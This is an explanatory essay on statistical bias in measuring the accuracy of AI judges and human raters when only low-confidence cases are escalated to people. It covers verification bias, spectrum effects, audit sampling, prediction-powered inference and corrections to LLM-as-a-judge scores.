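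These figures assume that the reference labels are correct. If the company uses the raters' answers as labels instead, it measures how often the AI disagrees with raters who are wrong a quarter of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the AI and the raters would disagree on 45% of the escalated cases if their mistakes were independent (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25). If the raters erred only on cases that the AI also got wrong, the disagreement rate would be just 15%, and the AI would look much more accurate than it is.

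### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when only some patients get a definitive diagnosis. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented programme that scans 500 people for cancer. A biopsy settles whether a patient has cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to people with abnormal scans, and a few people with normal scans also have one.

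| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found by biopsy | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

An analyst who uses only the 115 biopsied patients will conclude that the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy patients, a specificity of 58%. Both figures are far off because people with normal scans made up 80% of those screened but only about a third of those biopsied, a problem called verification bias.

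In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a simple correction. It assumes that patients who had no biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result:

corrected sensitivity = N₊d₊ / (N₊d₊ + N₋d₋)

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and d₊ and d₋ are the shares of biopsied patients in each group who had cancer. Multiplying each group's size by its share gives about 67 cancers (100 × 50/75) among patients with abnormal scans and 50 (400 × 5/40) among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the same method gives a specificity of 91%. The scan is therefore specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of how it looked before the correction.

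Verification bias used to be very common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Another found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980.

The correction works only if, among patients with the same scan result, those who have a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who don't. This assumption fails when a doctor orders a biopsy despite a normal scan because of a worrying symptom. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values, such as the share of abnormal scans that turn out to be cancer, are unbiased even without a correction if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision.

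An escalation rule meets this requirement unusually well when a program applies the threshold and nothing else about a case affects whether it is escalated. The 40% in the running example is then a sound estimate of the AI's error rate on cases below the threshold, but not if cases also reach people by other routes. For example, users tend to report the worst of the posts that a moderation system approved, so moderators who see only the reported posts will overestimate how often the system's approvals are wrong.

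Like the weights described earlier, the correction needs some labels from every group, so it fails under a hard threshold. The AI's overall error rate is

0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × r

where r is its error rate on the routine cases. The escalated labels carry no information about r, so as far as they go, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Nobody would believe 91%, but it is other knowledge about the AI that rules it out.

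*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses IP1-PROSTAGRAM, a real screening study that came close to this situation. In the study, 403 men had three tests for prostate cancer, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. All three were negative for 221 men. Only one of these men had a biopsy, because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. The basic correction applies his result to the other 220, so it would count either all or none of them as having significant cancer. Day and colleagues note that the method's assumption fails by design when nobody with negative results gets checked, and they repeat an earlier recommendation to check a random share of such people.

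Checking only a few of the cases that would normally go unchecked may not be enough to correct the error rate reliably. In the example above, 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer. If only 2 had, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average, but they varied from study to study about as much as they would if each study had only 100 people and tested them all. One published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the women who were checked would have lowered it to 70%.

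The same difficulty arises when an AI rarely makes confident errors. A reviewer who checks 40 of its routine cases may find no errors or two errors, which would extrapolate to either zero or 425 errors across 8,500 cases.

### Spectrum effects

Even when every patient gets a definitive diagnosis, a test's sensitivity and specificity may not hold for other patients. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study with too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients can make a test look better than it is. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer that seemed very promising at first but later proved disappointing.

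Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this happens. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when some measurement, such as blood sugar, passes a cut-off. Any test has some error, so it is most likely to misclassify people whose true value is close to the cut-off. Its accuracy therefore depends on how many such people the study includes. In two simulations, 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when many people were near the cut-off, compared with 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy were further apart.

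The difference can mislead a doctor. In an invented example from the same article, researchers compare hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and find that a new test has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 97%, but the figures are 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with sore throats and similar symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first pair of figures, but only 50% based on the second.

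Whereas these studies overstate accuracy, an escalation rule usually makes both the AI and the raters look less accurate than they are, because it removes the clear cases and keeps those near the cut-off. This is separate from the effects of prevalence described earlier, on the share of flags that are correct and on raters' own standards, but all of them can happen together.

Spectrum effects are common in real data but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every one-point rise in prevalence. If that rate held over a larger range, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 50% would lower specificity by 4 to 20 points.

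*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a figure from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group. Similarly, people's 25% error rate is correct for the escalated cases, and a company could use it to decide how many raters should vote on each one. But it would be a mistake to use it as the human baseline for the whole job.

Measuring accuracy for each type of case and weighting the types by how common they are can leave most of the error in place, because it assumes that the escalated cases are only as hard as the rest of their type. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 cases are factual questions and 3,000 are requests for advice. People get 20% of the 500 escalated factual questions wrong and 27.5% of the 1,000 escalated requests for advice, which makes 375 errors as before, or 25%. Weighting by type gives 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 27.5%, or about 22%, which is barely closer to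 the true 8.85%.

### Testing a classifier near its boundary

The same problem arises in active learning, where the only labelled cases are often the ones the model chose. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, asked whether a developer could use those labels to estimate the model's accuracy while it was still learning. They used a very easy task in which each case is a single number. The two classes follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the best boundary is at 0.

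The best possible classifier is right on about 93% of ordinary cases in this task. Its chance of being right is only 68% for a case 0.25 from the boundary, but over 99% for a case 2 away. These figures follow from the shapes of the curves. The classifier's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on how close the test cases are to the boundary.

The researchers took 30 labelled cases at various distances from the boundary and estimated accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on some of the labels and tests it on the others. Cross-validation strongly underestimated the true accuracy when the cases were close to the boundary, as they would be under an escalation rule, and tended to overestimate it when they were far away.

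Kottke and colleagues compared five estimation methods and found none reliable, including one that weighted each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. The levelled weights described earlier did remove the bias from an estimated loss. Weighting was probably unreliable here because they had at most 50 labels and drew them from a narrow band, which left few easy cases to give extra weight to. They also used only one small dataset, with a single set of labels for each condition, so the comparison is better evidence that the problem exists than that weighting can't solve it.

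One method seemed accurate on the hard sample, but only because two errors roughly cancelled out by chance. The method estimates accuracy from the classifier's own confidence, which was too high, while the sample was harder than the real task. A developer who validated the method on such a sample would have trusted it for the wrong reason.

### Benchmarks built from failures

Benchmark designers often select hard cases on purpose, because a test that every model passes can't show which models are better. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that are easy for most people but that AI models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A question could enter the benchmark only if at least one model on a panel of five, later seven, got it wrong at least once in four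 attempts. The researchers also wanted a wrong answer to look absurd coming from such a capable system.

They then tested 18 models. On a single try, the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly, and the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered 68.7% correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model gets all four right on four attempts each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this measure and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 18.6%.

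These scores are good evidence that even leading models are inconsistent on some easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the failures are not just quirks of the models on the panel. But the scores can't be converted into a rate of mistakes in everyday use, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark isn't a uniform sample of everyday queries.

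An invented example shows why the conversion is impossible. Two models each answer 95% of everyday questions correctly. One has a 5% chance of getting any question wrong, while the other always fails on the same 5% of questions. A researcher builds a benchmark for each model from questions it got wrong at least once in four attempts. The first model will score about 95% on its benchmark, because those questions are no harder for it than any others, while the second will score zero. Real models are somewhere in between. On average, about half of the shortfall in the main score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries.

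Selection could also affect the ranking. The panel eventually had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, that mix would make the benchmark a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took four of the top six places. This is a guess, and OpenAI's models may simply be better at these tasks.

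The choice of subjects also affects the scores. More than half of the question families test vision or spatial reasoning, where models did worst. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score was 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but 69.9% on vision, so it would probably score higher overall on a benchmark with the same mix of subjects as an ordinary text chatbot's traffic.

A separate filter had the opposite effect on the human baseline, raising it. Four people attempted each of 315 original questions without tools such as calculators and answered correctly 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that failed quality checks. On the remaining 136 original questions, people's accuracy was 90.8%.

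Some of that increase would happen even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose four people answer each question, and each person has an 80% chance of solving it. By chance, more people will solve some questions than others. If the researchers keep only the questions that at least three people solved, the recorded accuracy on those questions will average 87.5%, but four new people would still average 80%. To avoid this, researchers can use one group of people to choose the questions and another to set the baseline.

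Dropping the questions that people found hard makes sense for a benchmark of easy tasks, but it favoured people over the AI. Even so, 12 of the 18 models beat the human score of 90.8% on a single try, though the models also answered the variants and people answered only the original questions. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that those 12 models are at least as accurate as one unaided person on such questions, since the selection would tend to hide that result rather than produce it. It doesn't support a comparison of consistency, because nobody asked the same people to answer each question several times.

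### When people won't do the work without AI

A human baseline can be skewed even when no AI decides which cases people get. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The baseline was the time they took without AI.

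METR's first study, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Its second study started in August 2025 with 57 programmers, and 30% to 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Other programmers declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

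Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it happens after the programmers have chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose half of their tasks take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and the other half take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Across all the tasks, AI cuts the total time by 63%. If the programmers submit only the first kind, the measured cut will be 10%.

In the second study, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first study, and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred some people, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

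The missing tasks are the ones people would have done slowest on their own, so the human baseline looks faster than it should. An escalation rule makes it look slower, because the missing cases are the ones people would have found easiest. METR is considering giving programmers a fixed list of tasks, or paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but probably drive away more of the programmers who rely on AI most.

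### Customer support after AI takes the easy contacts

If AI removes the easy contacts from a support team's queue, the team's average handling time and error rate should rise even if everyone works exactly as before. A manager therefore needs to separate the change in the mix of cases from the change in performance. With p(x) and q(x) as the shares of each type of case before and after, and h(x) as people's error rate on that type,

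change in error rate = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] h_before(x) + Σ q(x) [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of performance. In the running example, suppose people used to decide all 10,000 cases, with an error rate of 8.85%. After the company introduces the rule, their logged error rate is 30%, rather than the 25% expected from the change in mix alone. Of the 21-point rise, about 16 points come from the mix and 5 from worse performance. The same formula works for handling time.

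The best measured evidence comes from an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 647 support workers and about 681,000 chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI that handled some standard requests. They took over when it got into difficulty and handled all other requests themselves. The remaining workers had no AI.

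The AI handled 11,069 chats, and people took over 65% of them. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish, which removes much of the effect of differences in the mix of chats. Durations in the table are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. Customers gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Change in duration | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts within a week |
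|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | +21% | None | None |
| Algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | None |

Escalated chats took longer than similar chats without AI, but the duration includes the time before a worker took over, so it doesn't show that workers spent longer on them. In chats with frustrated customers, workers accounted for only 43% of the exchanges. They also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats, which Wang and colleagues interpret as workers giving up on chats that seemed beyond saving.

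The matching can't show whether a customer who became angry with the AI would have become angry with a person too. The algorithm picked out chats that had already gone badly, while the matched chats were only similar at the start. Some of the difference for frustrated customers may therefore come from customers who would have been hard to please anyway.

On chats that the AI never handled, workers with the AI finished about 2% faster than workers without it, and customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher. The mix of issues was stable, so this looks like a real improvement in performance, probably because workers switched away from these chats less often. Only about 6% of all chats were of the kind the AI could take, so the experiment can't show what happens when AI takes most of the easy work and people do little except escalated cases.

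HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, made a much larger shift when it moved simple queries to its website and app, though this involved digital self-service rather than AI judges. According to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but the average call took 21% longer, up from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. Total time on calls fell by only 6%.

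The auditors suggest that simple queries may have moved online, that advisers may have become less efficient, or that customers who got through may have raised more issues at once. They could not separate these explanations. By a rough calculation, if simple queries moving online were the whole explanation and the remaining calls took as long as before, the 22% of calls that disappeared would have averaged just under three minutes each. That seems short for even a simple call to a tax office, so something else probably contributed.

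Evidence on errors is weaker. Advisers failed to follow procedures fully in 23% of the contacts that the tax authority reviewed in 2019–20 and 34% of those it reviewed in 2023–24. The authority changed how it drew the sample between those years, and the National Audit Office warns that the figures aren't directly comparable.

Trade publications describe rising handling times as a familiar result of automation but disagree about the cause. ICMI, which writes for contact-centre managers, suggests that longer calls may just mean that AI is filtering out the simple ones. Call Centre Helper's *How AI Agents Are Quietly Reshaping Handle Time, Sentiment, and QA Scores* attributes them to AI agents that misunderstand customers and then hand them over late, without all the details. The first explanation is a change in the mix of calls, while the second is that the same request becomes harder to handle.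 Neither article offers measurements that could distinguish the two explanations.

Comparable measurements from content moderation are even harder to find. A moderation company could produce some from its own records if people once decided every post. It would run the current AI on those old posts, find the ones the escalation rule would have sent to people, and calculate how often people got them wrong and how long they took. If moderators now do worse on escalated posts than people did on those old ones, the rule's selection of posts can't be the reason, although posts may have become harder over the years.

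## Correcting the bias by sampling routine cases

A company can fill the gap in its human labels by having people label some routine cases too. A program draws these cases, called an audit sample, at random, regardless of the AI's confidence. Each routine case then has a known chance of human review, called its inclusion probability, which the company stores with the label.

In the running example, suppose the company audits 500 of the 8,500 routine cases. Each routine case has an inclusion probability of 1 in 17, so each audited case stands for 17 routine ones and gets a weight of 17. Every escalated case already has a human label and gets a weight of 1. We assume for now the labels are correct.

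| | Cases | Labels | Weight | AI errors found | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Routine | 8,500 | 500 | 17 | 20 | 340 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | | 620 | 940 |

Applying the weights lowers the AI's estimated error rate from 31% (620 of 2,000 cases) to 9.4%, which is the true rate. An audit would find 20 errors on average, but a real one might find 14 or 27. The 95% interval is therefore about 4% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points for the routine error rate, and about 9.4% plus or minus 1.4 points for the overall rate.

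The weights work only if the routine cases are drawn at random. If a manager picks the ones that look interesting, nobody knows how likely each case was to be picked, so the cases can't be weighted.

Some cases can have a higher chance of being audited than others. The 8,500 routine cases in the earlier example included 500 posts in a dialect that the AI handled badly, with a 30% error rate. A simple random audit would include about 29 of these posts, too few to estimate their error rate well. The company could instead audit 100 of the dialect posts (weight 5) and 400 of the other 8,000 cases (weight 20). On average it would find 30 errors in the first group and 9.5 in the second, so the estimated total would again be 30 × 5 + 9.5 × 20 = 340 errors. The company would know the dialect error rate to within about 8 percentage points instead of 16, and the interval for the error rate across all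 routine cases would shrink slightly, to about 1.5 points either side.

### When the auditors make mistakes

People get 6% of the routine cases wrong in the running example, more than the AI does. Suppose that one rater labels each audited case, that the cases are yes-or-no questions, and that the rater's mistakes are independent of the AI's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.04 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.96 = 9.5%

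A company that counted every disagreement as an AI error would estimate the AI's error rate on routine cases at 9.5%, more than twice the true 4%. The better the AI is relative to the raters, the larger the share of apparent AI errors that are rater errors.

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which a more careful reviewer or a panel settles the disagreements between the AI and the rater. An audit of 500 cases would produce about 48 disagreements. A perfect adjudicator would find that the AI was wrong in about 19 of them and the rater in about 29. The AI's estimated error rate is then 3.8%, which is slightly low because in about one of the 500 cases both were wrong and so agreed.

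That shortfall grows if people and the AI get the same cases wrong. If the rater also got half of the AI's 20 errors wrong, adjudicators would see only the other 10, and the estimate would fall to 2%. Adjudicating a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal the problem. Hiding which answer came from the AI also helps, since raters in the fact-checking study tended to adopt the AI's verdicts when they saw them.

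Another option is to have three raters label each case. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time and disagrees with the AI on 5.0% of cases. That is much closer to 4%, but it takes 1,500 labels, whereas one label per case with adjudication takes 500 labels and 48 careful reviews.

The company can also use repeated labels to measure the raters and then subtract their mistakes. Two raters who are each wrong a share h of the time will disagree with each other on 2h(1 − h) of cases. If they disagree on 11.3%, h is 6%. With d as the rate of disagreement between one rater and the AI, the AI's error rate is

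(d − h) / (1 − 2h) = (0.095 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 4%

This also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If two raters share a standard that is too strict, they will give the same wrong answers, and h will look smaller than it is.

### Using the AI's answers in the estimate

Sometimes the company wants to know about the cases themselves, such as what share of posts break the rules. The AI has an answer for every post, but some of its answers are wrong. People give better answers for only a few. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the AI's answers supply a first estimate and a random sample of human labels corrects it:

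estimate = average AI answer on all cases + average of (human label − AI answer) on the sample

Suppose the AI flags 12% of 10,000 posts. In a random sample of 500 of them, the AI flagged 10% and people flagged 12%. Adding that 2-point difference to the AI's overall rate of 12% gives an estimate of 14%. The human labels alone would give 12%, but the AI flagged a smaller share of the sample than of all the posts, which suggests that the sample happened to contain fewer violations than usual. If people and the AI disagreed on 30 of the 500 posts, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points, compared with ±2.8 for the human labels alone.

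The estimate is unbiased however bad the AI is, because the average gap in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average gap over all the posts. But a bad AI widens the interval, and either a bad AI or a shortage of unlabelled cases can make it wider than if the company had ignored the AI. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that multiplies the AI's contribution by a factor tuned to the data. In a test on satellite images of the Amazon, the human labels alone beat the original method when few unlabelled images remained, and the tuned version beat both.

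The sample in this method is a simple random one. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of a human label vary from case to case:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [f_i + (Y_i − f_i) ξ_i / π_i]

Here n is the number of cases, f_i is the AI's answer to case i, Y_i is the human label, and π_i is the inclusion probability. ξ_i is 1 if a person labels the case and 0 otherwise. Take a post that breaks the rules (Y = 1) but that the AI cleared (f = 0), with an inclusion probability of 0.1. Nine times in ten nobody looks at it and it contributes 0. One time in ten a person labels it and it contributes 1/0.1, or 10. It contributes 1 on average, which is the correct answer. The same holds for every case, so the whole estimate is unbiased as long as no inclusion probability is zero where the AI might be wrong. (The levelled weights for active learning do a similar job when cases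 leave the pool one at a time.)

Zrnic and Candès also derive the best way to allocate a fixed number of labels. The inclusion probability should be proportional to the typical size of the AI's error on that kind of case, which for yes-or-no questions is the square root of its error rate. In the running example, the square roots are 0.63 for escalated cases and 0.2 for routine ones, so an escalated case should be about three times as likely to be labeled as a routine one. The table applies this to 2,000 labels used to estimate what share of the 10,000 posts break the rules.

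| Division of the labels | Escalated cases | Routine cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every case | 300 | 1,700 | ± 1.2 points |
| All escalated cases, plus an audit | 1,500 | 500 | ± 1.4 points |
| In proportion to the expected error | 716 | 1,284 | ± 1.0 point |

If the labels were only for measurement, most of them should go to routine cases, because there are so many more of them. A company that needs a person's decision on every escalated case can't divide its labels this way, so its estimate is a little less precise. It still gets an estimate, which it would not if it used all 2,000 labels on the cases where the AI was least confident.

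In tests on real data, the gain from choosing cases cleverly rather than at random was often smaller than the gain from using predictions at all. One test estimated what share of Americans approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, using a model that guessed each person's answer from details such as their age, education and party. For the same precision, active inference needed over 85% fewer survey answers than a method without the model, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with a simple random sample. On census data about age and income, the saving over prediction-powered inference was over 60%.

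Confident errors are the main danger for this method. A case the AI is almost certain about has an inclusion probability near zero, so if a person does label it and finds a mistake, that mistake gets a very large weight. With an inclusion probability of 0.001, one mistake counts as 1,000. Zrnic and Candès therefore blend the rule with simple random sampling. In a half-and-half blend with a budget of 2,000 labels for 10,000 cases, that inclusion probability rises to about 0.1 and the weight falls to about 10. Zhang and colleagues' system, CARE, also sends people some of the cases it is confident about, with a set probability for each.

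How much to blend random sampling with sampling the least certain cases depends on how much the company trusts the AI's confidence. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, returned to the election survey with a model trained on little data, whose confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. Sampling the least certain people then gave less precise estimates than choosing people at random. Their method estimates how large the model's errors are, allows for error in that estimate, and picks the blend that does best in the worst case. On this survey it beat both alternatives. They prove that with enough data, the best blend is never worse than either, if the estimate of the model's errors is good. Language models are often overconfident, so a company that audits one should probably stay fairly close to random sampling at first.

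The same correction can be used in training. The method of Xia and colleagues, which subtracts the AI judge's bias from the training loss, failed under an escalation rule because routine pairs had no human labels. An audit provides labels for some of those pairs, and the weights give these labels their proper influence on the loss. The company should keep part of the audit out of training, however, because it will need those labels to evaluate the new model.

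### Correcting a judge's score

Many developers report only the share of a chatbot's answers that an AI judge marks as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

corrected accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

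Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity), and half of a chatbot's answers are correct. The judge will pass 60% of the answers (half of 90% plus half of 30%). The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. With this judge, the raw score is too high for any chatbot whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any above it, so raw scores understate the differences between chatbots.

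To learn the two rates, the developer needs a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in this set, the corrected estimate of 50% has an interval of about 9 points either side, however many answers the judge marks. If people had instead marked 200 random answers from the chatbot, the interval would have been about 7 points either side. For a chatbot that is right half the time, the correction is more precise than having people mark random answers only if the judge is right at least about 85% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark to judge.

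The formula allows the calibration set to contain a different share of correct answers from the test set, a difference that would bias prediction-powered inference. However, it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A company that calibrates the judge on its escalated cases would violate this assumption, because those are the cases on which the judge does worst.

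In the running example, suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 60% on escalated cases and 90.6% overall, and that 70% of the chatbot's answers are correct. The judge will mark about 66% as correct. Correcting that figure with the overall rates gives the right answer, 70%, but using the rates from the escalated cases gives an impossible 131%.

When a judge's accuracy depends on something such as the length of an answer, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the answers by that feature, estimating the judge's accuracy rates separately for each group, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. The same method could work with routine and escalated cases as the groups, if an audit provides labels for the routine cases. The method treats human labels as correct, so the audit labels need adjudication first.

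Reusing old calibration labels for a new chatbot is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark biology answers from two models. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for one model and 1.53 for the other, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using one model's calibration for both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better.

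The cause is the small denominator. Suppose two chatbots are each right 70% of the time, and the judge is right 65% of the time about the first and 75% about the second. The judge passes 56% of the first chatbot's answers and 60% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first chatbot's rates gives 70% and 83%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 13. Fiedler advises developers to check the judge's rates for each model before they share a calibration set. A company that replaces its chatbot therefore needs some new audit labels even if it keeps the same judge.

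### How many labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning this kind of study. Suppose a developer wants an average human rating as precise as n* human reviews would give on their own. If the AI rates N items and people review a random share π of them,

n* = N / [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

R² measures how well the AI's ratings predict the human ones, from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect prediction. If R² is 0.7 and the AI rates 2,000 items, people need to review only 65 to match the precision of 200 human reviews without AI ratings. If the AI rates 400, they need a little over 90. More AI ratings reduce the number further, but never below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60.

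When the AI is better at some kinds of item than others, people should review more of the items it predicts badly. In Kim's example, the AI rates 500 items of one kind, with an R² of 0.8, and 500 of another, with an R² of 0.3. The plan that matches 200 human reviews with the fewest reviews takes 94, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. A poor split could take 195. But the gain over reviewing the same share of both kinds was modest, at most about 13% when the AI was much better at one kind and barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

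R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and an escalation rule can bias that estimate. A pilot that used only escalated cases would make the AI look almost useless, and the developer would collect far too many reviews. A pilot that used only routine cases would make the AI look better than it is, and the main study would then be less precise than planned.

A company that audits routine cases also needs to know what the audit might miss. The table assumes that the labels are correct and that there are far more routine cases than audits.

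| Audited cases | 95% interval if the error rate is 4% | Highest plausible error rate if the audit finds none | Chance of finding an error that affects 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 3.8 points | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | ± 1.7 points | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.2 points | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | ± 0.7 points | 0.1% | 95% |

The third column follows the rule of thumb that if n random cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. A company that audits 100 routine cases can learn that its AI isn't failing on one in ten, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%.

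### Discarded documents and negative smears

Lawyers have used audits like this for years. In a large lawsuit, a program ranks documents by likely relevance, lawyers review the ones near the top, and the rest go into a discard pile. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when the pile is large. Suppose the pile holds 900,000 documents and a sample of 2,000 includes 10 relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 0.5%, but it implies that the pile holds about 4,500 relevant documents. If the lawyers had already found 45,500, they have about 91% of the total. If they had found only 4,500, they have half. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample included only 10 relevant documents. The pile could plausibly contain anywhere from 2,200 to 8,300 relevant documents,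 so in the second case the lawyers may have found between 35% and 67% of the total.

Medical laboratories in the United States must do something similar. When a technician screens a cervical smear and sees no sign of cancer or its precursors, the patient normally has no further tests, so nobody would notice a mistake. Federal rules therefore require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the smears their technicians judged negative. New York's Wadsworth Center (2016) required laboratories to choose these smears at random from the whole caseload, including patients at increased risk. Rescreened slides also counted towards the reviewer's daily workload limit, which stopped laboratories from treating the audit as extra work to rush through. The rules published by the Illinois General Assembly apply the 10% minimum to each technician separately and require records that allow periodic review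 of each technician's performance.

Rescreening a tenth of the smears can't catch most mistakes. Suppose a technician clears 5,000 smears in a year and 10 of them are abnormal. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the abnormal smears in the sample, each mistake has an 8% chance of being found, and the laboratory has a 43% chance (0.92^10) of finding none of them. The rule is better at exposing a technician who misses many abnormal smears, and knowing that any slide might be rechecked may make technicians more careful. An AI judge won't become more careful because of an audit, so a company benefits only from being better able to spot a judge that makes many mistakes.

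### Checking raters with known answers

Audits also give the company cases for checking its raters. Once adjudicators have settled the answer to an audited case, the company can put that case, unmarked, into other raters' queues and see whether they get it right. Because the answers are fixed, if the company keeps using the same kind of case, a change in the raters' results from one month to the next can't come from a change in the cases. The company also has to replace the cases before raters begin to recognise them.

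Raters should not be able to tell which items are tests. Technicians who read cervical smears must pass a proficiency test at least once a year. According to CMS, the federal agency that oversees the programme, the share who passed at the first attempt rose steadily over the first three years of nationwide testing. The technicians may have become better at reading smears, or better at taking the test. People may also be more careful during a test than in their routine work.

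Small tests measure one person's accuracy imprecisely. The smear test has 10 slides and a pass mark of 90%. If every slide counted equally, someone who is right on 90% of slides would fail 26% of the time, and someone who is right on 80% would pass 38% of the time. Known-answer items in a queue have the same weakness. If a rater sees 100 of them in a month and 20 are violations, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Reducing that to 8 points would take about 100 violations, or five months at this rate. Results for the whole team are much more precise and would be the first place to look for a drifting standard.

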